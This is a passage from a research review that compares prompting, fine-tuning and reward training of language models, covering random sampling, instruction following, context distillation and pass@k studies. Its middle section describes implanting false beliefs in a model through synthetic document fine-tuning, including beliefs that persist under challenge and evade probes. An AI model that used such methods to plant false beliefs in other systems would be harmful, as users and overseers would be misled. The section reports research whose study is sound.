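Hu and colleagues used the equal rewards in a different objective, taken from generative flow networks, which trains the model to write each text with probability proportional to its reward. The loss compares two possible stopping points in the same text and penalises any mismatch between the ratio of their probabilities and the ratio of their rewards. With equal rewards, the only solution is a uniform distribution. After this training, the divergence was 0.0000975. Hu and colleagues plotted 512,000 draws. With that many draws,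 a perfect uniform sampler would show an average divergence of about 0.0000977 through chance alone. If they calculated the divergence from those draws, the fine-tuned model was indistinguishable from uniform.

They point out that supervised fine-tuning would have worked as well here, because anyone can generate uniform random numbers to train on. Their method matters more when the probability of a text is easy to calculate up to a constant factor but samples are hard to get.

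Filling in a missing sentence is a problem of that kind, and the earlier proofs rule out a fast exact method for it in general. Hu and colleagues took five-sentence stories and removed the fourth sentence. In one story, a student who thinks he is a talented poet meets a boy called Carl. In the missing sentence, Carl tells him that he isn't very good, and in the last sentence he gives up poetry because of this. The reward for a candidate sentence was the probability that a language model gave to the whole story with that sentence in place, which is proportional to the sentence's conditional probability given the rest of the story.

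Hu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, which is smaller than GPT-J. They first trained it on the full set of training stories because none of the pre-trained models they tried gave plausible stories a high enough probability. They then compared three ways of filling the gap in 100 new stories.

| Method | Similarity to the original sentence (BERTScore) | Coherence as rated by GPT-4, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
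| Prompt giving the beginning and the end | 0.081 | 2.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.094 | 2.7 |
| Distribution-matching fine-tuning | 0.184 | 3.4 |
| Original sentences | – | 4.3 |

The ranking is clear, but neither score measures the distance from the correct conditional distribution, which nobody could calculate. By the end of training, the target was also slightly sharper than this distribution. The prompt baseline was weak because a small model trained on plain stories has had little chance to learn what the labels "Beginning", "End" and "Middle" mean. Newer models follow such labels far more reliably.

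### Asking current models for a stated distribution

However, following instructions well does not seem to be enough for sampling. Researchers have repeatedly asked recent models to sample from a distribution stated in the prompt. The request defines the correct distribution in these tests, whereas the correct predictions in the coin experiments followed from the training data. The tests therefore measure how well a model samples from a distribution described to it.

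Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When asked for "1" 49 per cent of the time, all eight answered "0" nearly every time, and just above 50 per cent they switched to answering "1". Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, but setting it to the maximum for Gemini 2.5 Pro changed almost nothing. In a problem from genetics, five models correctly reasoned that they should choose option A with probability 40 per cent, but almost never chose it.

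Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 standard distributions. When each of 1,000 numbers came from a separate request, ten models failed the statistical test on every distribution, and the other model passed on one. The errors were large, although tests with 1,000 samples can also detect small ones. For a coin that should give "1" with probability 0.7, eight models were off by about 0.3, the same error as always answering "1".

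The failures also occur in ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to describe a person in a coat, with the coat's colour equally likely to be any of seven. Llama 3.3 made the coat green in 96 per cent of its descriptions.

Asking for many samples in one response helps, because the model can see its earlier answers and compensate. With this method, the best model in the same study passed 40 per cent of the distributions, but the median model passed only 7 per cent. The samples are also not independent. When Yang and Zhang asked for ten answers, each with a 15 per cent chance of being "1", most models gave exactly one "1" in the great majority of runs, whereas independent draws would do so in about 35 per cent. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports better results, with larger models generating samples well and sometimes matching the target more closely than a true random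 sampler does. That closer match could come from the same kind of compensation.

Fine-tuning may have caused much of the problem. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) examined the probabilities that two pairs of models gave to the digits 0 to 9 when asked for one at random. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave each digit a probability between 5 and 14 per cent, while the fine-tuned version gave one digit 66 per cent and another 31 per cent. The KL divergence from uniform was about 0.04 for the base model and 1.55 for the fine-tuned one. The second pair, from the OLMo 3 series, showed the same contrast. The test covered only two pairs of models and one simple distribution, but it suggests that failures of released models are weak evidence of what prompts can do to a base model.

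The trained models had learned the shapes of the distributions but lacked a source of randomness. When Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters converted it into a sample from a uniform or bell-shaped distribution, and the samples passed statistical tests.

The limit on mixtures applies to a single fixed prompt, so a user could get around it by choosing between two prompts at random. To generate each sequence from the two-coin mixture, the user would toss a fair coin outside the model and use the result to choose between a prompt with 40 heads in 200 flips and one with 160. Each sequence would then have very nearly the distribution of one of the two coins, and each coin would be equally likely.

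A model can supply the randomness itself if the prompt tells it how. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) instructs the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from the string, for example by adding the character codes and taking a remainder. Small biases in the characters largely cancel. If each code is independently odd with probability 0.7, the sum of ten codes is odd with probability within 0.0001 of one half.

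Having models generate a long string to randomise their choices brought their answers closer to the stated probabilities across five models and five sets of options, except in one case where the plain prompt was already accurate. When two options had unequal probabilities, DeepSeek-R1's error fell by 98 per cent on a standard measure of divergence. Gu and colleagues found that asking a model to choose its own seed for a random-number program failed because the model favoured certain seeds. These results are compatible if a long string collects randomness from many tokens while a short seed depends on only a few.

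Fine-tuning can improve sampling without such a procedure. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests for samples from 24 families of distributions. When they tested 12 other families, the median reduction in error was between twofold and fourfold. The new families included a mixture with four peaks, although no training family had more than one peak inside its range.

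The improvement carried over to requests such as naming a random city, where the number of plausible first tokens grew by a factor of 10 to 100. Some models became worse at arithmetic. Hu and colleagues achieved a far larger gain, but they trained and tested on the same distribution, whereas this test used new ones.

### When nobody knows the mixture

Genewein and colleagues argue that limits found in an idealised setting hold at any scale. Their argument is more convincing for new tasks than for mixtures. If a model is a mixture of tasks, no prompt can make it produce behaviour that none of the tasks contains. But whether a prompt can select a particular mixture depends on the tasks, as the exceptions show. A large model has learned from instructions, program code and descriptions of random processes, so it may well contain tasks that turn a description into a mixture. The success of the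 random-string prompt suggests that some models contain such tasks, at least after fine-tuning.

Nobody can list all the tasks in a large model, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to say what counts as a substantially new task for such a model. If a prompt fails, the task may be missing, or the prompt may be too short or badly chosen. If fine-tuning then succeeds, it may have taught the model something new or only raised the share of a task that was already there. A large model may also depart from the Bayesian ideal because its data, capacity and training are limited, and chatbots are trained further for aims other than predicting text.

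Even for the ten coin flips, we can't tell which prediction is correct for such a model without knowing its training mixture. After 6 heads and 4 tails, the probability of another head should be 0.5 if such records usually come from fair coins, 0.583 if every bias is equally common, and 0.765 if half the coins have a bias of 0.2 and the other half 0.8.

For a condition on the text itself, filtering the model's own output gives the correct distribution, regardless of which tasks produced that output. Kim and colleagues could therefore check their fine-tuned model on texts containing "amazing". But for a condition on the process that produced a text, such as which coin was flipped, the text may not contain enough information to filter reliably.

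## Experiments that put the same content in the prompt or in the weights

Nobody can calculate the correct distribution for a large language model the way one can for coin flips. Researchers can still write a fact or instruction in the prompt, or train the weights on the same content, and compare how the model behaves in each case.

### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, treat 24 false claims as true. They described each claim in a "universe context", an account of several paragraphs about a world in which the claim holds. They grouped the claims by plausibility:

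- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS countries in January 2025
- false but conceivable events from before that point, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- technical falsehoods that sound plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- "egregious" claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

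For prompting, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (text that a developer places before a conversation), and the team kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights that link a subject to a fact about it, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on generated documents that presuppose the claim. A language model wrote 40,000 of them per claim, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The team trained a LoRA adapter on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Including the web pages made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated answers.

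They counted a belief as deep if the model applied the claim in related tasks, held to it under pressure, and represented it internally much as it represents true statements. To test the first property, they gave the model tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. For the cake claim, these included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. Prompting and synthetic documents both passed this test, except on some egregious claims. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a claim and leaving the others unchanged.

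Prompting also failed when the models were challenged. In one test, the team told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. The first test may be unfair to prompting, because a model could interpret an instruction to disregard what it was taught as an instruction to disregard the system prompt. The debate included no such instruction. Extra reasoning made little difference to the trained models. When Qwen3-32B reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens, it changed its position partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases.

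The conditioning view would predict roughly this result. A system prompt is an observation that somebody wrote certain words, and later text can lead the model to discount them. Training changes the predictions the model starts with, before any prompt.

For the internal test, the team used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted claims as true, whether the claims came from a prompt or from training on documents. In a stricter test, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell them apart. These probes identified most of the false claims. Among the false claims implanted by training on documents, however, they missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.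 Even when a probe identifies a claim as false, this doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have picked up on quirks in the generated documents, such as an unusual number of words expressing surprise.

The egregious claims held up worst. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. For one egregious claim, the rate of agreement was 80 per cent after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50 per cent after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents. The probability that the original model gave to the false answers explained about 60 per cent of the variation in success between claims. This fits the view of fine-tuning as an update on a prior, since Bayes' rule would also make an improbable claim harder to establish.

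### The same data, read or trained on

Slocum and colleagues compared a short prompt with about 20 million tokens of training text, so training's advantage might come from the amount of text. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used the same data for both methods. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, then scored its answers to multiple-choice questions.

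One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For half of the celebrities, the name always came before the description. In the test, the model had to choose the name that matched a description from four options. Its accuracy was close to perfect with all 3,600 examples in the prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

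The fine-tuned model always chose names from the other half, which had appeared after descriptions in training. This is a reasonable prediction of the training text, where the tested names never followed a description. But the model had learned how the documents were written without learning the fact they reported. Updating on the fact itself would make the name more likely after the description, as well as the description more likely after the name.

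Prompting also worked better than fine-tuning for deduction. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", a model should conclude that all troff are yomp. A model fine-tuned on 69 such pairs scored above chance, but a model given them in the prompt did much better. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model succeeded partly through word association, which happens to give the right answer for some forms of argument.

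A larger dataset imitated an encyclopaedia, with 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects. Made-up words replaced the real ones, so "gruds are abmes" stood for "dogs are mammals". Putting documents in the prompt again beat fine-tuning on reversals and deductions, although the prompt held only an eighth of them because longer prompts caused interference. Fine-tuning alone did get some reversals right on this dataset. A model that has to get from "birds include eagles" to "eagles are a type of bird" can also use a separate statement that eagles have wings. Both methods struggled when the data stated only one fact about a category.

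The remedy was to add inferences from the data to the training set. For each sentence, a model wrote rephrasings and reversals, so "trillips are taller than zax" also produced "zax are shorter than trillips". It also read the whole dataset and wrote out what followed from each document when combined with the others. These additions all followed from the original data, so they contained no new information. Fine-tuning on the original data plus the additions was about as accurate as putting the original data in the prompt on the celebrity test, and often more accurate on the encyclopaedia.

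The advantage of putting the data in the prompt has limits. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse on some tests, including deductions, with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning on it. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made prompting much less accurate. On an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, prompting was better with a few examples, but only fine-tuning improved steadily as the number of examples grew. All the main results come from one family of models, though other researchers had already found the failure on reversals in several other families.

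These findings agree with those of Slocum and colleagues more than they first appear to. A model wrote the synthetic documents from a detailed account of the false world and spelled out many of that world's consequences. When the team instead fine-tuned on 40,000 paraphrases of the account, the fine-tuned model answered direct questions just as well but did much worse on indirect ones. In both studies, fine-tuned models reached conclusions several steps away mainly when the training text covered the subject in many different ways.

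### Many instructions at once

Developers usually give instructions in the prompt, which can hold hundreds of them. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* introduced IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report that includes up to 500 given keywords. Of the 20 models tested, the best included 68 per cent of the keywords when given all 500. Kutomanov's survey of such tests, *Instruction Capacity* (2026), reports that some reasoning models were almost flawless up to a threshold number of keywords and then deteriorated quickly, while other models declined steadily or lost most of their accuracy early. Most of the errors were omissions.

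Even a score of 68 per cent overstates how well the prompt imposes its condition, because the condition requires every keyword to appear in the report. If a model follows each instruction with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of following them all falls quickly as the number of instructions grows.

| Chance of meeting each instruction | All 10 | All 100 | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
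| 95 per cent | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99 per cent | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9 per cent | 99% | 90% | 61% |

This effect appears well before 500 instructions in tests that require a model to meet every one. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The instructions averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Kutomanov reports that even the best model followed fewer than 30 per cent of them completely. A model that met each constraint nine times out of ten would meet all 12 about that often. In another test in the survey, with 10 to 160 rules, almost every answer from each of five models broke at least one rule once there were 80, regardless of the list's format or position in the prompt.

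Measured compliance also depends on the method of checking. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that GPT-4o's success rate on single requirements ranged from 62 per cent, for using a given character an exact number of times, to 100 per cent, for adding a title. Kutomanov reports that when the same project tested ten requirements at once, a program found that 21 per cent of answers met all ten, while a language model acting as judge passed 66 per cent.

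Kutomanov's own experiment uses instructions of equal difficulty. For each rule, the model must replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program can check every replacement. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow up to 37 or 38 rules with 95 per cent of replacements correct, but only about half as many when the text was full of words to replace.

Newer models do better on the keyword test. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in 2026 and reported the results in a blog post, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. A company's blog post is weaker evidence than a published study, but the 2025 results are probably out of date. The arithmetic in the table still applies. Even if the error rate on 500 keywords fell from 32 per cent to about 3 per cent, a report containing all of them would be extremely rare,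 assuming independent errors.

### Long conversations

Models can also follow an instruction less reliably as a conversation continues. *SEQUOR* (2026) took constraints on style, language and format from real conversations and tested whether models kept to them for 50 turns. According to Kutomanov, accuracy fell by more than 11 per cent between the first turn and the last with a single constraint, and by more than 38 per cent with several at once. In a setting where the constraints changed over time, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a large Qwen3 model stayed above 70 per cent throughout, but most other models fell below 60 per cent by turn 50. The constraints in force always appeared within the previous 15 turns, so the models had not simply lost access to them.

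*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) reports steeper declines on problems in which constraints accumulate. Between the first turn and the tenth, accuracy fell from 72 to 6 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 93 to 40 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Much of this decline could be the effect shown in the table. If every turn added one constraint and the model met each as reliably as the first, accuracy after ten turns would be 4 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 48 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. This effect can't explain *SEQUOR*'s result for a single constraint, because no constraints accumulated there.

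Repeating the instructions often restores their effect. In a 2024 test that Kutomanov describes, models had to follow up to six requirements scattered through a conversation about images. Listing all of them again at the end raised compliance by 22 percentage points on average. So part of the difficulty was finding the instructions, and a developer can reduce that part without training. These experiments show where prompts weaken, but none of them put the same long list of rules into the weights, so they don't show whether fine-tuning would do better.

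### Searching for a prompt or training on a reward

The rules in those tests were fixed in advance. A developer who has a way to score answers can instead search for a better prompt, and use the same scores that reward training would use. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared the two approaches. Their method improves a prompt as follows:

1. It runs the current prompt on a few training examples and records the model's reasoning, its answers and any feedback, such as error messages from a compiler.
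2. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt scores higher on the same examples, it joins a pool of candidates, and the method scores it on a separate validation set.
4. The next prompt to revise comes at random from the candidates that do best on at least one validation example, so a prompt with an unusual strength can survive a poor average.

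One task was to answer questions that need information from several documents. The starting prompt for the second search was a one-line instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of what the model had found so far. The final prompt for GPT-4.1 mini included the advice that the missing documents often concern a broader subject than those already found. For example, if the summary gave the population of one parish in Madeira but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the archipelago's population.

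Agrawal and colleagues did the reward training with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, using 24,000 attempts at the task. On Qwen3 8B, the optimised prompts beat GRPO by an average of 6 per cent and by up to 20 per cent over six tasks, using as few as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. The tasks covered mathematics, following instructions, protecting private information and checking claims against documents.

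The result shows that changing the weights does not always achieve more than changing the prompt, but it does not show that a prompt can match whatever reward training could eventually produce. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of attempts with GRPO, so 24,000 may have been too few. The methods also received different information. GRPO learned from a numerical score for each attempt, while the prompt writer could read why an answer had failed.

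The comparison also measured average scores, which don't show whether either method preserved the base model's proportions among good answers. The model also had to be able to follow the advice once it was written down. A paragraph about choosing search terms helps a model that can already search, but there may be no paragraph that can teach a skill that takes many examples to learn.

### Turning a prompt into weights

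Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it behaved with one. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the prompt c followed by a query u. The student sees only the query, and training adjusts its weights until its responses have the teacher's probabilities. With enough capacity and training, the result for every query in the training set is

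π′(y | u) = π(y | c, u)

Context distillation usually trains the student to reproduce what the teacher writes. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes the response instead. The teacher, with the prompt in its context, computes probabilities for each token, and training minimises KL(π′ ‖ π(· | c, u)). The student is therefore also corrected after mistakes that the teacher might never have made.

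If the teacher is the student's starting model, this is a form of reward training with β = 1 and the reward

r(u, y) = log(π(y | c, u) / π(y | u))

Combining this reward with the KL penalty cancels the terms in π(y | u) and leaves −KL(π′ ‖ π(· | c, u)). Jermyn's method of imitating a prompt rewarded tokens for appearing in the text, whereas distillation reproduces the prompt's influence on everything that follows and gets its reward from the model.

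The student also copies the prompt's flaws. In the earlier example, a student that perfectly distilled the prompt "The following review is positive" would still write the occasional negative review and too many one-liners. Distillation moves the condition that the prompt imposed into the weights, and this may not be the condition the developer meant.

Measuring how much of a prompt's effect survives distillation requires the original model's scores with and without the prompt, and the distilled model's score without it. If these were 70, 40 and 64, the distilled model would have kept 24 of the 30 points the prompt added, or 80 per cent. *When Context Returns* (2026), which distils system prompts optimised for each model, creates its no-prompt baseline by emptying the system prompt but keeping the markers around it, so that missing markers can't affect the comparison.

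The experiments on facts are indirect evidence that a large part of the effect can survive the move from the prompt into the weights. Lampinen and colleagues had a model generate inferences with the data in its prompt, then fine-tuned on those inferences. On reversed celebrity descriptions, the fine-tuned model did about as well without the data in its prompt as the original model did with it. Ordinary fine-tuning on text doesn't directly match the teacher's probabilities, but here it moved the benefit of reading the data into the weights in much the same way.

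Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on conversations that began with a system prompt, which set out the false account and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the system prompt for the test, the model no longer accepted the claims. They suggest that training had affected only the model's role-playing. A simpler explanation may be that the original model, given that prompt, would already produce most of the desired answers, so training would have little to change in the weights. In context distillation, by contrast, the student doesn't see the prompt, so it can produce the teacher's answers only if its weights change.

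Hiding the prompt from the student during training doesn't guarantee that the student will reproduce the prompt's effect on new queries. *Doc-to-LoRA* distinguishes training on a single query from training on many, and a student trained on one may learn only what that query requires. Every new prompt also needs its own round of training. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that this is too slow for interactive use and proposes training a single mapping once to convert any new context into a form the model can use without rereading it.

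### Whether the context window is still a limit

A model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once. Hubinger and colleagues used this limit to argue for fine-tuning, since training on a very long observation can supply more evidence than a prompt can hold.

Context windows have grown since then. The prompted model, text-davinci-003, accepted about 4,000 tokens, while Google says the Gemini 1.5 models can handle millions. By the earlier count of bits, a prompt would need about 10 million tokens to match an adapter with 10 million parameters. That is about 2,500 times the older window but only about ten times a window of a million tokens. A larger adapter would widen the gap again.

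The number of training tokens is a poor measure of the evidence they contain. Slocum and colleagues found that false beliefs began to appear after 1 to 5 million tokens of documents, and their main runs used about 20 million, far more than a million-token window could hold. But all those documents elaborated an account of a few paragraphs, which fits easily in a prompt. Much of the training text served to make the model use the account in many situations. Neither pasting the whole account into the prompt nor adding 20 example exchanges, eight of them about the false claim, matched training on the documents. A closer comparison would put about 2,000 of the documents, or a million tokens, in the prompt.

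A model also may not make good use of everything in its window. Lampinen and colleagues cut their largest datasets to an eighth of their size for this reason. Kutomanov describes a test that required models to find a fact by meaning rather than by matching words. Of 13 models with windows of at least 128,000 tokens, 11 lost more than half their accuracy when the text grew to 32,000 tokens. Those models are now old and newer ones may do better, but the theorems on long prompts give a reason to expect some dilution of attention in any model with bounded attention scores.

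The argument also assumes that training on an observation has the same effect as putting it in the prompt. The reversed celebrity descriptions are a clear counterexample, and Slocum and colleagues provide another. They began every synthetic document with a notice that someone had inserted it into training data to make models believe something false. When asked whether such a document was trustworthy, the models easily recognised that it was not. But training on the labelled documents still implanted the more plausible claims almost as well as before, and was noticeably less effective only for the egregious ones. If training on a document had the same effect as reading it in the prompt, the models should have taken the notice into account.

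## Measurements of whether reward training stays within the base model's distribution

If reward training only conditions the base model, the trained model should solve the problems that the base model could already solve, only more often. Texts with equal rewards should also keep their relative odds, so if the base model writes one correct proof three times as often as another, the trained model should too. Researchers have tested these two predictions mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

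### Pass@k

Researchers usually test the first prediction with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers average this over a set of problems. A problem with p = 0.01 will usually look unsolved after one attempt, but its pass@256 is 0.92.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared starting models with versions trained on pass-or-fail rewards. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better in mathematics, code and problems with images. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at k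 = 128. In one training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 such problems that the base model had solved in one test, 24 had at least one valid solution. They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. It was similar to the probability of the base model's own more probable answers, though this check covered only two problems. They concluded that reward training had made existing reasoning more frequent and added nothing fundamentally new. A model trained on solutions written by a stronger model scored higher than its base model at every k.

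Exact reweighting of the base model would not make the curves cross, although many people read the crossing as a sign that reward training merely reweights that model. With a 0-or-1 reward, the ideal update multiplies the odds of success on every problem by the same factor, exp(1/β). This factor is greater than 1, so success becomes more likely on every problem the base model sometimes, but not always, solves. When β = 0.33, for example, the factor is about 21.

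| Model | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| Ideal update | 90% | 17.5% | 54% | 100% |
| Model that has lost B | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The ideal update does not fall below the base model at any k. If the curves cross, the trained model has become worse at some problems, which is evidence that training departed from conditioning. This need not contradict the derivation, which covers only the training prompts and assumes a KL penalty. Yue and colleagues tested mostly on other problems and left the penalty out of most of their own runs.

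### Longer training and larger tests

Critics replied that the models had not been trained for long enough, or on enough kinds of task. Their main example is ProRL, Nvidia's 2025 recipe for prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its developers argued that reward training can substantially extend a model's reasoning in areas where the base model is weak.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared ProRL's models with their starting model on 3,404 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Some of these differences would occur by chance. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, then nearly half the time only one of two batches of 1,000 attempts will include a solution. But chance would produce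 about as many gains as losses, so it can't account for 175 losses and only 48 gains.

The results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier ProRL model solved 96 per cent of questions in one attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the starting model, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tried. On questions about counting legs, it solved 28 per cent in one attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30 per cent and the starting model 40 per cent.

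In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) questions how strong the evidence for the crossings is. The points on a pass@k curve reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each k cannot show that two curves cross. Yang applied a joint test to nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one passed, narrowly, and none passed after a correction for running many tests. The crossings may still be real, because tests of this size often miss small losses. For ProRL, Yang put the chance of detecting the estimated loss at about one in five.

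The limit on answer length also matters, because an answer cut off at the limit counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model from which ProRL was trained was cut off in 31 per cent of attempts, while DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same model, was cut off in 12 per cent. On the same problems, DeepScaleR showed no crossing at that limit but a statistically supported one at 32,000 tokens.

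Yang used the longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, and confirmed crossings for two models with 1.5 billion parameters, meaning that each trained model led its starting model at few attempts but trailed it at many. ProRL led its starting model by 11.4 percentage points at one attempt and trailed it by 2.1 points at 128. The results did not support a loss for two models with 7 billion parameters.

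Other results from 2026 also point in different directions. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a small mathematics model, given 256 attempts at each problem, lost 6.3 per cent of problems after reward training and gained 5.4 per cent. Because the two figures are so close, chance could explain much of both. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent, which would be a difference of one problem on a test of 30.

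The clearest expansion comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. The reward-trained model outperformed its starting model at every k up to 256. At k = 256, it solved 96.3 per cent of about 300 problems, compared with 85.7 per cent for the starting model, and missed only one problem that the starting model solved while gaining 33. The starting model had already had supervised fine-tuning for the task, so this is not a comparison with a base model. Still, the result counts against any general rule that reward training narrows what a model can solve.

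### The problems that training loses

Two problems from a 2024 competition provide a sharper test of the ideal update. ProRL's starting model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts, raising its odds of success about 37-fold. Under the ideal update, the odds for the other problem should have risen by the same factor, giving a success rate of 82 per cent, but ProRL never solved it. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because the ideal update would give 66 per cent even if the starting model's true success rate on that problem were only 5 per cent.

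Yang found that ProRL's whole loss at 128 attempts came from 33 of the 1,060 problems (about 3 per cent), which the starting model had solved at least once and ProRL never did. ProRL usually finished its answers to these problems, and more than half of the time it gave the same wrong answer. When given the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to some of them, ProRL solved them in only 17 per cent of attempts. Most other hard problems became easier, so training had not simply moved probability from hard problems to easy ones.

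*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to correct answers that are too rare to appear in training. GRPO compares a small group of answers to the same problem. If the model answers a problem correctly 1 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Every answer in such a group gets the same reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. Updates from other problems change the same weights and can make the correct answer even rarer.

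*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) instead models training as reweighting strategies that many problems share. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of geometry problems by algebra and 20 per cent by drawing a figure. If algebra earns more reward on the training problems, the model may almost stop drawing, and it would then rarely solve a problem that requires a drawing. This would explain how two problems with the same initial success rate could end up with such different ones. It would also mean that training had imposed a condition on the strategy, when the developer intended one on the answer.

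### Negligible probabilities

Reward training cannot go beyond the base model's support, but this limit rules out very little because practically every text is in the support. Even a correct proof with probability 10⁻³⁰ is in it, though nobody will ever sample that proof. If training made the proof common, the model would have a new ability in any practical sense, even though the support had not changed.

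The ideal formula allows a trained model to solve a problem that the base model never solved, provided that training comes across a successful solution to reward. A pass@k result that shows this therefore cannot refute the conditioning account.

Wu and colleagues replace support with accessibility, which requires the chance of success to exceed a stated threshold. Sampling attempts can only put bounds on that chance. If 8,192 attempts all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 0.04 per cent, but it could be 0.01 per cent or zero. Extrapolating from fewer attempts is unreliable, because success rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 both usually give no successes in 256 attempts. Yang found that curves fitted to 256 attempts could not reliably predict which model would be ahead after 4,096.

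Yue and colleagues, Yang and *AuXSpec* all sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a "top-p" of 0.95. The top-p setting keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability at each step, and sets the probability of the rest to zero. A solution that needs one of the discarded tokens therefore can't be sampled, even though the model gives it positive probability.

Pass@k measures whether a model finds a correct answer within k attempts, and comparing results problem by problem can show which problems the model became able or unable to solve after training. Pass@k doesn't show whether the model's method is new, because training may make a familiar method succeed more often or produce a new method that reaches the same answer. It also doesn't test the second prediction, because a problem counts as solved whether the model can produce one correct solution or fifty.

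### Sampling the base model differently

Another approach is to look for the gains in the base model without changing its weights. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled from the power distribution, in which each text's probability is proportional to its base-model probability π(x) raised to a power α above 1. This favors texts that were already probable, without using any information about which answers are correct. They report that single answers sampled this way were about as accurate as those of a model trained with a leading reinforcement-learning method, and sometimes more accurate.

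*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that the power distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole texts, whereas sampling at a low temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a model begins with "A" 60 per cent of the time and otherwise with "B", and that "A" has ten equally likely continuations while "B" has only one. At α = 2, the power distribution begins with "B" 82 per cent of the time, because the single text after "B" has probability 0.4 and each text after "A" only 0.06. Sampling at the corresponding low temperature begins with "A" 69 per cent of the time.

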